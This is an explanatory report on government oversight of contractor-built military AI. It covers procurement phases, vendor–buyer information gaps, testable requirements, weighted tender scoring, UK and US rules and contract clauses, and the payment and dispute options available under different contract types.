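# Government oversight of contractor-built military AI

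## How militaries buy AI and what vendors know that buyers do not

Armed forces and defence ministries increasingly buy artificial intelligence, such as software that searches drone footage for vehicles, guides a drone after jamming has cut its radio link, or answers a staff officer's questions. Companies build most of it. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, cites Stanford University researchers who traced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024 to industry. They also put corporate investment in AI that year at more than $250 billion. By comparison, Congress recently appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI efforts across the government.

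A defence buyer (the ministry, armed service or agency that pays) tends to know much less about an AI system than the vendor, the company that builds the model or system. How far the vendor's work has gone before the buyer gets involved strongly affects whether the buyer can still influence how the system is designed, trained, tested and updated, or has to rely on what the vendor says about it.

### The buying sequence and the building sequence

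*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Goussac and Boulanin (2026) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides a typical military procurement into six phases. The military assesses its operational requirements, then specifies technical requirements to match. It explores suppliers and invites bids. It evaluates the bids, negotiates and selects a winner. Then it manages the contract and delivery, and finally it reviews the purchase. Countries vary a lot in how they do this. Some purchases are of mature, off-the-shelf products, while others begin with long research and design work alongside a supplier.

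GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an accountability framework for federal agencies, divides the building of an AI system into four phases: design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring. The work in these phases includes setting out the system's concept, collecting data, building models, validating the system, assessing its effects in use and, if necessary, retiring it. Most current systems rely on machine learning, in which a model infers its rules from training data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so the choice of data is as much a design decision as the choice of software. Engineers who find a weakness during monitoring return to earlier phases to collect data and train the model again, and a vendor may repeat this development cycle many times during one contract.

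When a ministry commissions a new AI system, the six procurement phases at first line up fairly well with the stages of the system's life cycle. The buyer sets requirements before or during design, and these become the engineers' brief. Development and deployment fall within the contract and delivery phase, when the buyer can supply data, watch tests and refuse to accept the result. Monitoring fits badly because it continues for as long as anyone uses the model, while a procurement review looks back on a purchase. Monitoring may also lead to retraining, which has no obvious place in the six phases. Goussac and Boulanin note that for AI the procurement phases often overlap and repeat.

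When a military buys an existing model, the vendor has finished design and most of development before the military drafts its first requirement. The military can then use its requirements only to screen products, unless it has enough money or importance to get the vendor to change one.

### Built to order, built in, or rented

A buyer has the most opportunities for oversight when a system is built to order, but it may not use them. Maven is a US programme that uses machine learning to identify potential targets in imagery for people to assess. Its officials told GAO that the Department of Defense (DOD) first funded it without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities quickly, and that they then could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables.

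Other AI reaches the military through an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into its own product. The buyer has a contract with the integrator but perhaps none with the model's vendor, so any demand about training data depends on a commercial agreement that the buyer did not write. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says that large contractors' subcontracting in Britain may shield the AI in their platforms from direct competition. The ten largest suppliers of the Ministry of Defence (MOD) take 39 per cent of its procurement budget, while much of the country's AI talent works in smaller specialist firms.

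Vendors may also include AI that the buyer did not request. The US General Services Administration, a civilian agency, bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that the agency had not required. CSIS wants all MOD procurement officers to have basic AI training, partly so they can recognise an AI component in a product whose main purpose is something else.

Companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, mainly for civilian customers, and militaries mostly rent them. Under "AI as a service", the supplier provides the capability and keeps updating it, usually through a cloud platform. In July 2025 DOD signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. The combined maximum of $800 million equals about a third of one per cent of corporate investment in AI in 2024. A vendor would not redesign its main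 product for a defence ministry on the basis of revenue alone.

The military's relationship with AI vendors involves more than revenue. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, used records that The Intercept sued to obtain and described close ties between the US military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The military also uses these companies' models on a large scale. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ...*, reported that versions of ChatGPT and Grok have joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. Tuning adjusts a model that the vendor has already trained, so it gives the buyer a chance to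 shape the model that it did not have earlier.

The openings differ by phase as well as by kind of supply:

| Development phase | System built to order | Model inside an integrator's product | Frontier model as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Buyer writes the brief | Buyer specifies the product, but the model often exists already | Buyer chooses among finished models |
| Development | Buyer can supply data, set tests and inspect work | Buyer depends on what the integrator can obtain from the vendor | Vendor controls training; buyer may negotiate some tuning |
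| Deployment | Buyer tests the system and can refuse delivery | Buyer tests the whole product, and the model inside it less easily | Buyer tests the service, negotiates terms of use and can withhold approval |
| Continuous monitoring | Buyer can order retraining if the contract provides for it | Integrator and vendor may each change the software | Vendor normally sets the pace of updates; buyer can retest or leave |

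Real purchases mix these forms. An integrator can build a frontier model into a custom system. The buyer may then have a strong say over the screens and workflows but almost none over the model behind them.

### Hidden information, hidden action and unfinished contracts

Economists analyse such relationships with the principal-agent model, in which a principal delegates work to an agent that has its own aims and whose actions the principal cannot fully observe or control. In *An Economic Analysis on Risk Sharing, Incentivization, and Defense Procurement Contract Design*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Miller and Clift (2025) apply the model to major American weapons programmes. The government wants a capability that works, on time and at a reasonable cost; the contractor wants profit, growth and a strong market position. These aims can conflict even when the contractor acts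 in good faith. It can honour every term and still, for instance, meet the schedule by settling for a less mature design. Because Miller and Clift use theory and simulation and study large weapons programmes, their thesis is more useful as a way to think about AI contracts than as evidence of how those contracts turn out.

Before signing a contract, the buyer cannot tell a good offer from a poor one because the seller holds the relevant facts. Economists call this problem adverse selection. Price is a familiar example. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, points out that the Pentagon relies largely on contractors for the data it needs to judge whether their prices are fair. The Pentagon's inspector general has issued more than 20 reports on overcharging since 1998.

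With AI, undisclosed training data can matter more than undisclosed costs. The US disaster agency FEMA bought a model that assesses storm and flood damage from aerial images. Its officials expected the model to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training data. A buyer who knows where the training images came from can foresee that failure and test for it. Otherwise, the buyer has only an accuracy figure, which may hold only for the places the vendor chose. An army buying a target-recognition model faces the same problem, with worse consequences.

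Hidden action, or moral hazard, arises after the contract is signed. Suppose a vendor has promised to test a drone's recognition software by day, at night and in fog. The vendor falls behind schedule, drops most of the fog runs and reports a single average score. The score meets the contract, and the buyer cannot tell from it that tests are missing. Choosing the vendor more carefully would have helped only a little, since even an honest and competent firm comes under pressure when it is late. The buyer needs access to the test records, or tests of its own.

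Even if vendors and buyers hid nothing from each other, a contract could not foresee everything, and AI changes unusually fast. A ministry may sign for one version of a model and be offered another eight months later. If the contract doesn't say who retests the model, who pays for the testing, and whether the ministry may keep the old version in the meantime, the outcome depends on bargaining power at that moment. The General Services Administration runs a battery of tests on new versions of leading models, partly to determine whether they justify prices that are often much higher. JSP 936, the British MOD's AI directive, calls for continuing assurance (documented evidence and argument that a system meets its requirements) whenever someone modifies a model, but CSIS finds that this has not yet become concrete contract terms.

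Drift is a change in a model's performance caused by changes in its operating conditions or input data, rather than by a new version of the software. An adversary can cause drift by repainting its vehicles.

Economists usually advise keeping contracts flexible while the task is uncertain and making them firmer as it becomes clear. This advice is harder to apply to AI, because a system under constant revision may never reach a settled stage. Miller and Clift describe government leverage as strongest at the outset and weaker once the contractor is entrenched and other systems depend on its work. They add that the buyer is hardly a single actor. Contracting officers, programme managers, engineers and lawyers each see part of the contractor's performance, and the person who signs may never learn what the others know.

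The Pentagon now rents AI from several vendors, which should preserve some leverage, but leaving one of them still takes time. On 27 February 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier threatens national security. Vincent reported that the Pentagon was still moving classified work off the company's models more than six months later.

### Trusting, verifying and shaping

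A buyer that knows less about a system than its vendor can trust the vendor, verify its claims or shape what it builds. Trusting means accepting the vendor's account of the system, whether in a sales presentation or a signed assurance. Verifying means getting evidence that does not depend on the vendor's word, either from the buyer's own tests or from an outside evaluator. Shaping means changing how the vendor designs, trains, tests or updates the system.

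Buyers can easily mistake a vendor's paperwork for verification. A contract that requires the vendor to certify its model as reliable has some value because it gives the buyer someone to hold responsible, but the buyer learns nothing new about the model. Goussac and Boulanin stress the difference between demanding assurances and checking them independently, and conclude that states need either their own technical experts or third parties they can rely on.

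Verification also covers only what the buyer decides to check. In *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, Tucker (2026) reported that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing. Such testing can show whether a service protects its users' data, but not whether its answers are good enough for planning a supply convoy.

Shaping gives a buyer the most influence over a system, but it does not necessarily make the system safer. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a user's request. The military was trying to loosen the vendor's own limits on how a frontier model behaves, though the request alone does not show that OpenAI trained anything differently. Goussac and Boulanin warn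 that close collaboration may also let industry shape what the military thinks it needs.

The stances overlap in practice. If the buyer announces a demanding test early, the vendor has a reason to build for it, so verification can shape a product before testing begins. The need for speed pushes buyers towards trusting the vendor. In an earlier essay for SIPRI, Goussac observed that buying off the shelf may be much quicker than commissioning a system, but gives the military less control over design, development and testing, and a higher risk of fielding something unsuitable or unsafe.

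### Three frictions

Procurement rules are supposed to narrow the gap between what vendors and buyers know. A Lawfare article on the Anthropic dispute argues that the US framework is now being used to settle questions it was never designed to answer. Goussac and Boulanin attribute the problem to three frictions between AI and traditional procurement.

One tension in buying AI is between speed and deliberation. The US Air Force's F-35 fighter began as a concept in the mid-1990s, and the first deliveries came in 2011. Palantir and Anduril, two firms that stand to gain from faster buying, told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. Government buyers have also described delays. Senior officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, by which time the agency is no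 longer buying innovation. But buyers also use the slow stages to ask questions and record who is responsible for what. FEMA, pressed by deadlines on a different AI purchase, used an existing contract instead of negotiating a new one, and then found that it could not require the vendor to test the system after award. In April 2026 the MOD opened a three-month procurement track for software and AI; contracts above £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years. CSIS welcomes the pace but doubts that it helps with drift, data rights or the shortage of people able to evaluate a model.

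Traditional procurement also fits AI poorly because it assumes that requirements stay fixed while a project moves from one formal stage to the next. Software engineers knew in the 1980s that this process suited their work badly, and it suits machine learning even less because models are repeatedly trained and retrained. Buying AI as a service accommodates constant updates, but it leaves testers and certifiers without the fixed, finished product they expect to examine. Updates also complicate legal review. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to review the legality of new weapons, but nobody has settled when a retrained model counts as new.

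The conflict between the opacity of AI systems and the buyer's need for assurance is probably the hardest to remove. Aircraft and missiles are predictable enough that engineers can measure and repeat their results under the same inputs and conditions. Mathematical methods of proving reliability are difficult to apply to machine-learning systems, so testers depend on simulations and field trials. These give only a partial picture, and testers often cannot explain the failures they find. GAO distinguishes two reasons for a "black box": the software may be inherently hard to understand, or the vendor may keep its workings secret for commercial reasons. Negotiation can reduce secrecy, but it cannot produce an explanation that the vendor's own engineers lack. The buyer must then decide whether to wait until the system meets established standards or develop new standards for a technology that may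 never meet the existing ones.

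## Requirements and selection criteria set before a system is designed

A buyer can first influence an AI system when it writes the system's requirements and sets the criteria for selecting a contractor. Most armed forces start from broad principles. The US Department of Defense, for example, declared in February 2020 that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. But an engineer cannot build to a word like "traceable", and a contracting officer would struggle to reject a product for not meeting it. Goussac and Boulanin therefore want militaries to turn such principles into "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before they invite bids. These would include acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documents and test protocols.

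### From a principle to a contract duty

Traceability means, roughly, that people can work out afterwards how a system arrived at its output. An army that wants a tool to answer staff officers' questions from a library of intelligence reports could borrow wording from *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of a contract clause by the General Services Administration (GSA). That draft would have required an AI system that works through intermediate steps to summarise them, record which model handled a request and why, and show how it retrieved its data, with links to the sources and the relevant excerpts.

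The draft sets no maximum error rate, so the army has to choose one. In this example, which uses invented figures, the army requires the tool to link every factual statement to the passage that supports it, and allows wrong or missing links in no more than 2 per cent of answers. To test this, evaluators ask the tool 500 questions that the bidders have never seen and check every link by hand.

A pass mark of ten faulty answers out of 500, which is exactly 2 per cent, is lenient because a tool with a true failure rate of 3 per cent would still pass by luck roughly one time in nine. If the army wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than 2 per cent, it can accept only four faulty answers. A vendor's tool would then need a true failure rate of about half a per cent to pass nine times in ten. Such a tool could be much harder to build, so the requirement has to include the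 pass mark as well as the percentage.

The army then uses the requirement to choose between bids. Bidders must meet the 2 per cent limit, and those that do better get extra points. Each bidder submits a sample log and its own test results, and the army runs a shorter version of the test on each prototype. The army announces these rules in the invitation to bid, while bidders can still design their retrieval software around the log.

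Finally, the contract requires the winning bidder to deliver the log in an agreed format and to pass the full test before the army accepts the tool. It also specifies who repeats the test after an update.

Passing the test would show that the links are correct, but not why the model preferred one report to another or whether its summary of the intermediate steps matches what the model computed. The contract duty is narrower than the principle, and some narrowing is probably unavoidable when a buyer makes a principle testable.

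The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI called for evaluation criteria that acquisition staff could use, along with standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and remedies. Goussac and Boulanin found it still unclear how such guidance works when the Pentagon buys quickly. Their example is Replicator, a programme that began in 2023 and aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months.

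### Entry conditions and weighted criteria

In *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Allenhöfer argues that governments should use tenders to influence design before engineers have fixed it. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, but it does not prescribe a technical means of doing so. Engineers determine much of how a system will do this when they choose training data, software architecture, test methods and the points at which a person can intervene. Changing those choices later is often difficult and expensive.

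She would divide a tender's requirements into two groups. Compliance with the law of war, broken down into criteria the buyer can verify, would be mandatory, and any product that failed would be excluded whatever its price. Explainability, traceability, robustness and auditability (how easily an outsider can examine the system and its records) would earn points.

Brave1, a Ukrainian state programme that connects military units with technology firms, reportedly requires a legal and ethical review before funding a product or listing it on its online marketplace. Goussac and Boulanin found few details of how the reviewers work. Firms that apply for a listing will often have a product already, so the review may come too late to affect the main design choices.

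The weight given to a criterion can decide which bid wins. In the invented example below, two companies bid to build a drone's target-recognition software. The buyer gives each bid one combined score for performance, price and delivery, and a second score for assurance. If assurance has weight *w*, a bid's total is (1 − *w*) times the first score plus *w* times the second.

| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
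| Performance, price and delivery (out of 100) | 85 | 78 |
| Assurance (out of 100) | 40 | 90 |
| Total with assurance weighted at 5 per cent | **82.75** | 78.60 |
| Total with assurance weighted at 20 per cent | 76.00 | **80.40** |

Bid A wins when assurance is weighted at 5 per cent, and Bid B wins at 20 per cent. The two bids tie at a weight of 7/57, or about 12.3 per cent. At 5 per cent, Bid B would have lost even with a perfect assurance score, which would have raised its total only to 79.1. A company that foresaw this would have no reason in this competition to spend more than the minimum on assurance.

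With the higher weight, the buyer gives up seven points on performance, price and delivery. If that difference lies in how well the software recognises vehicles at night, soldiers will bear the consequences. The buyer also needs evaluators who can tell a bid that deserves a 90 from one that deserves a 40. If they score written plans without checking any results, a heavier weight mainly rewards companies that write good plans.

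Allenhöfer expects consistent scoring to influence where companies spend their research money. She thinks that if several large buyers adopted similar criteria, manufacturers would design their whole international range to meet them, much as firms outside the European Union often follow its rules. She is lead counsel at a defence technology company and a reserve lieutenant colonel in the German armed forces. Her proposal would favour companies that already invest in legal compliance. That is no reason to dismiss it, but it is a practitioner's argument about incentives, and she cites no tender as evidence.

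### What JSP 936 requires of British projects

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out many of its expectations in a standing directive, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Staff must apply it whenever the ministry's requirements lead to the use of AI, in every phase from before the first concept to disposal. They must take legal advice at the beginning of a project. If an AI component carries major risk or worse, they should also record why they chose AI over existing technology.

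The directive covers object recognition, command and control, decision support and language models for human resources, but excludes common office tools where the risk is low. Its principle of "understanding" is similar to traceability. The people concerned must understand a system and its outputs, and the design must explicitly provide the means to do so. For a tool that gives advice, staff should identify other sources of the same information so that they can judge how strongly the AI influences the operator's decision.

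JSP 936 also requires staff to identify the "military delta" when the ministry buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle that contains AI. This is the difference between the conditions the product was designed for and those of military use. Staff must then test for any loss of performance. A delivery drone that navigates well over a quiet suburb may do badly where an enemy is trying to deceive its sensors. The buyer learns of that weakness from the test, but the product has already been designed, so someone must pay to correct it.

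Most of these duties fall on the UK Ministry of Defence's own staff. The directive describes compliance as "a shared endeavour" with suppliers, but each project has to provide the specific terms that a supplier needs to price and design a system. The ministry chose not to include a scale of dependability. Confidence in a system must be proportionate to how much people rely on it, and the officials who own the risk judge whether the evidence is good enough. Projects may also adapt requirements that an application cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the added risk. This flexibility is sensible for a directive that covers both drones and personnel software. However, two projects could set quite different error rates for similar tools, and a company designing a product before it has a customer would have no target figure.

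### Weapons reviews and the gap for decision support

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of a new weapon, starting when they study or develop it, before any purchase. Lawyers can therefore take part in the design process. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

Legal review can change a weapon's design more easily when it happens early. A loitering munition, for example, is a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. A lawyer who sees an early sketch can insist that the operator be able to call off an attack in its last seconds, and engineers will then plan the radio link and software accordingly. Once the munition is built, the lawyer can approve it, restrict its use, reject it or send it back for an expensive redesign.

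Britain's reviews may come late for a growing share of its military AI. *Written evidence from Professor Aurel Sari*, submitted to a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026, contrasts the traditional route, in which the ministry identifies a need and specifies a system, with one in which companies build first, using private investment, and then look for a military customer. It quotes the defence company Anduril as saying "we don't wait for our customers to tell us what they need". The law of armed conflict (also called the law of war) does not directly bind private companies when they design a system. A start-up may therefore spend most of its money before the ministry's interest triggers a review, and in the worst case its product may turn out to be legally unusable.

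Sari explains that decision-support systems and various cloud services are not subject to mandatory Article 36 review because they do not count as weapons, means or methods of warfare. Yet a program that ranks possible targets for a commander may strongly influence whom an army attacks. JSP 936 partly fills this gap, since it covers decision support and requires the project to take legal advice. But Sari finds that the directive, though detailed on ethics, gives no systematic guidance on the law of armed conflict.

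JSP 936 leaves developers to obtain their own legal advice about developing their products. Sari objects to this for the law of armed conflict, because only the government can decide what Britain's obligations require. Many British AI companies are also too small to have the necessary lawyers. He wants the ministry to set performance standards for particular uses, including what kind of human involvement each one needs, and to give them to companies while they are still designing. The ministry is preparing a new edition of JSP 936 and revising its manual on the law of armed conflict, and both may help. Until it publishes such standards, officials would have difficulty applying Allenhöfer's entry condition to a British tender, because they would have no agreed criteria to check against.

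### Standard terms for finished models

The US government has tried to influence how commercial language models behave through standard contract terms. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requiring agencies to buy only large language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) then told agencies to include matching requirements in every new solicitation or order for such a model. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable, and do so before extending them.

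The Pentagon's guidance on AI procurement, issued on 20 October 2026, contains three templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The office that needs the model uses the first to select the transparency requirements for the purchase. The second is solicitation text that lists the documents vendors must submit to demonstrate compliance, and the third is contract language. Buyers may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, but compliance with the White House's principles is mandatory.

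Like the traceability example, these templates turn principles into requirements for bids and then contracts, but the principles are harder to test. Evaluators can check a model's factual answers against agreed sources, but they have no comparable reference for neutrality because people disagree about which answers are neutral. As Harper describes them, the templates rely on vendors' documentation, and according to the guidance, contractors further from the model's original developer will generally have less information to give. A military that buys a model as part of an integrator's product may therefore learn the least about it.

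GSA, whose contracts other federal agencies can use, has gone through three versions of its clause. The March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems were developed and monitored in line with the principles, and it let the government run its own automated benchmarks on those systems at any time. This fairly aggressive draft also barred systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies, but GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numerical values that training produces.

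GSA revised the draft in June after industry objected. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the changes. The new version applied only where a language model processed government data, and it dropped a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". Contractors would no longer have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. GSA would also have to give them written notice and a chance to correct any failure to follow the principles before ending the contract over it.

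Many companies were still unhappy with the revised GSA clause. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, described more than 75 comments, including one from Palantir asking GSA to withdraw the rule. Palantir objected to answering for other companies' models on its platform because it said it had no control over them. Nvidia worried that the duties could fall on publishers of open models who never handle government data and have no relationship with the government. A contractors' coalition argued that its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or compel the disclosure of intermediate steps that the clause demanded. The coalition's objection about disclosure applies directly to the army's traceability requirement if the winning bidder rents its model from someone else.

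PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but said the duties on developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were unworkable. EPIC (2026), a civil-liberties group, and three other organisations wanted GSA to remove the "unbiased AI" requirements because they were ill-defined.

GSA issued the final clause in late September as a deviation from its regulations, which let it take effect on 19 October, before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the final clause dropped most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model so that it prioritises accuracy and objectivity and acknowledges uncertainty. The government may test the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological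 content", and may suspend its use at any time. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs of at most 25 per cent of the affected order. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, adds that the duties extend to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate a model handling government data.

The words "design" and "train" refer to the development phase, which a customer buying a finished model can rarely influence. But a vendor could probably demonstrate reasonable efforts by pointing to training already done for all its customers. The government's tests may have more effect if vendors can tell what they measure, since a vendor that fails them could lose business. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who did not know exactly what "unsolicited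 ideological content" means. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said the revisions showed how technically and contractually unworkable the original requirement was.

### Whether requirements change designs

Requirements can influence a system most before it is built. The army in the traceability example could specify the retrieval software, the log and the screens that display sources, because a contractor would build those parts to order. If a rented model wrote the answers, the army could not specify that model's training data.

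Companies that build a system before they have a customer design it without seeing a tender. Published standards could reach them, which strengthens the case for Goussac and Boulanin's proposal that states make their expectations of AI suppliers public. A start-up could read error-rate or logging requirements on a ministry's website before designing its system.

It is hard to establish how often any of this works in practice. Allenhöfer, Sari and Goussac and Boulanin all argue for setting expectations early, and their reasoning about costs and incentives is plausible, but none of them gives a documented case in which a requirement or a scoring weight changed the design of a military AI system. The history of the GSA clause is better documented, but it mostly shows industry influencing the government. Companies objected, and GSA narrowed its terms twice in about seven months. A researcher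 trying to show an effect on design would need engineering records from before and after a tender, which belong to the vendors.

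## Contract types and the remedies they give the buyer

A requirement binds a vendor only once the vendor signs an agreement containing it. The type of agreement affects what the buyer can do if the vendor falls short, such as inspect the work, order a change, withhold payment or go to court. US forces obtain AI by four broad routes: buying a commercial product, negotiating a development contract, signing an agreement outside the normal procurement rules, or getting a model through an integrator.

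### Who sets the terms

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for US government contracts, and its Part 12 covers products that companies already sell commercially. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman calls Part 12 the most common route for federal AI purchases. Negotiations start from the vendor's standard terms. The government can ask for broader rights, but the vendor has to agree and often wants extra payment. An agency that gets AI as an add-on to its office software has even less room to bargain, because it would have to reopen the whole licence. The standard Part 12 clause lets the government test what the vendor delivers and reject it if it fails, but both sides must agree to any change in the terms.

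FAR Part 15 covers negotiated contracts, including those for developing something new. Tillipman says it gives agencies the most latitude to write their own terms on transparency, data and governance. A buyer could, for example, require access to training records or permission to attend the vendor's tests. The buyer can also order changes within the contract's scope without the contractor's consent, though it may have to pay more. Agencies often avoid Part 15 for AI because it is slow.

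An other transaction agreement is legally neither a procurement contract nor a grant, so most of the FAR does not apply and the parties negotiate nearly all the terms. Congress created the authority for NASA in 1958 and extended it to defence research in 1989. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, uses these agreements for prototypes. Under the unit's *Commercial Solutions Opening* (2026), companies send a short brief and then pitch in person or online. Those selected write a full proposal. Companies may propose their own licence terms during negotiation.

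Audit rights are mostly negotiable too, according to the Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023), but the head of GAO must have access to the records for prototype and production agreements worth more than $5 million. The guide advises officials to consider whether they need a right to make changes unilaterally, since they have to negotiate for it.

MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions* records that the Secretary of Defense made other transaction agreements the default for the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway in March 2025. Recent directives also aim to have companies pay as much of the cost of developing and testing new technology as possible, according to MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026). That saves public money, but a company that pays for its own development has less reason to let a customer direct the work.

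The integrator route can involve any of these three instruments, because the integrator also needs an agreement with the government. The military can enforce that agreement only against the integrator, and government forums may decline to hear disputes between the integrator and the model's vendor. In the dispute behind the Court of Federal Claims case *Dunbar Brown v. United States* (2026), GAO dismissed a complaint that a contractor had wrongly ended a subcontract, calling it a matter between private parties. A buyer that wants the vendor's test records therefore needs the integrator to require them in its agreement with the vendor.

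| Route | Who sets the terms | What the buyer may inspect | Who can order changes | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase (FAR Part 12) | Vendor's standard terms, unless it agrees to others | The delivered product | Neither side alone | Contract Disputes Act |
| Development contract (FAR Part 15) | Both sides, around many mandatory clauses | Work and records named in the contract | Buyer, within the contract's scope | Contract Disputes Act |
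| Other transaction agreement | Both sides, almost from scratch | Whatever they negotiate | Buyer, if the agreement says so | The agreement's own procedure, or possibly the Court of Federal Claims |
| Model through an integrator | Buyer with integrator; integrator separately with vendor | Integrator's product; the model only if the vendor allows it | Buyer may direct the integrator, but not the vendor | Depends on each agreement |

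### Paying for results

A buyer has influence over a company it has not finished paying. The Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone* lists several payment structures for other transaction agreements, including fixed prices, payments based on spending, and payable milestones. A company paid for its spending recovers much of its cost even if the model improves little. With a milestone, the government pays an agreed sum only when the company achieves a defined result. If the company misses it, managers have to examine the problem and decide what to do about the payment. Officials can also price later stages as options, which become part of the agreement only when the government exercises and funds them. FAR contracts can also use milestones and options, but the rules allow less freedom over their form.

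Prototype stages add competition. *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims* (McDowell, 2022) describes an Army helicopter programme that gave companies nine months to produce preliminary designs. The Army planned to choose two of the companies to build and test aircraft, and then to give one a production contract. At each stage the companies had a reason to work on whatever the Army would judge next.

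A company's largest reward is often the production award that follows a prototype. US law allows this award without another competition if the government awarded the prototype agreement competitively and the company completed it successfully. The Air Force used this route for software that schedules aerial refuelling, which replaced a handwritten whiteboard and saved about $200,000 a day in fuel. The Air Force gave the company a production agreement in May 2018, after it had delivered four applications.

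The Department of Defense advises officials to define success and agree on production prices while companies are still competing. If the definition covers only speed and accuracy, a company can earn the production award without providing the assurance evidence the buyer also wanted.

To illustrate how a milestone might work, suppose the Army signs a $6 million fixed-price agreement for software that recognises vehicles from a drone.

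| Milestone | What the company must deliver | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design and test plan | $0.6 million |
| 2 | Data card and model card | $0.9 million |
| 3 | Working software on the drone | $1.5 million |
| 4 | At least 85 per cent of vehicles found in daylight, in darkness and in fog, each measured separately | $2.4 million |
| 5 | Final report with complete test logs | $0.6 million |

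A data card documents a dataset, including where the images came from and how people labelled them. A model card documents a model and its intended uses. The Army runs the test for milestone 4 on its own footage. Courtney (2026) notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that a Pentagon testing manual already requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data.

The software finds 96 per cent of vehicles in daylight, 92 per cent in darkness and 70 per cent in fog. The average is 86 per cent, so the Army would have had to pay if the milestone had required 85 per cent overall. Under this agreement, however, the Army keeps the $2.4 million, and the company cannot reach milestone 5 either. The company has received $3 million and risks not receiving another $3 million.

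On those figures, the company would gain by spending up to $3 million to fix the problem. If it also sees a 30 per cent chance of a production award worth $10 million in profit, the limit rises to $6 million. Collecting footage in fog and retraining the model for $1 million would then be an easy decision. If the repair cost $8 million, the company would do better to abandon the work. The Army would then have a prototype that works in clear weather and would have saved half the price.

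A company that wants to keep its training data secret might withhold the data card, give up the $0.9 million for milestone 2, and continue with the contract. The Army can prevent this by making every later payment depend on the data card. That would not help if the company rents its model from a vendor that refuses to supply the information the card requires.

The agreement also has to set how many times the company may retake the test and who supplies new footage each time, since a company could tune its software to footage it has already seen. The Army has to run the test on time. The Department of Defense warns that companies may seek the right to terminate if the government is slow to act. When the buyer rents a finished model by the month, milestones give it little leverage, because it never owes the vendor a large sum for a future result.

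### Disputes under the FAR

Suppose the company says that the fog test was unfair and demands its $2.4 million. Under a FAR contract, the Contract Disputes Act requires the company to submit a claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government. That officer then issues a decision. If the company disagrees, it can go to an agency board of appeals or to the US Court of Federal Claims, as the Federal Circuit (2024), which hears appeals from both, explains. It has 90 days to go to the board, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Forum You Chose Yesterday May Control the Claim You File Tomorrow* (2026), and generally a year to go to the court.

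The company usually has to keep working while the dispute is pending. The government can write this duty into the contract, and the company earns interest if it wins (Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2025). The court mainly awards money and has no general power to issue injunctions (Dorsey & Whitney, *Contract and Grant Terminations*, 2025). Cases that reach the appeals court can take about ten years from the events in question.

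Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that such remedies are a poor way to govern military AI. She says the United States has moved towards "regulation by contract", in which agreements between the government and individual vendors set rules that should be set by statutes and regulations. Each agreement binds only its parties, so a limit negotiated with one vendor does not apply to a rival's model. If one party breaks the terms, the other usually gets money, but only months or years after the breach. Ending the agreement removes the technology altogether but cannot undo what has already happened.

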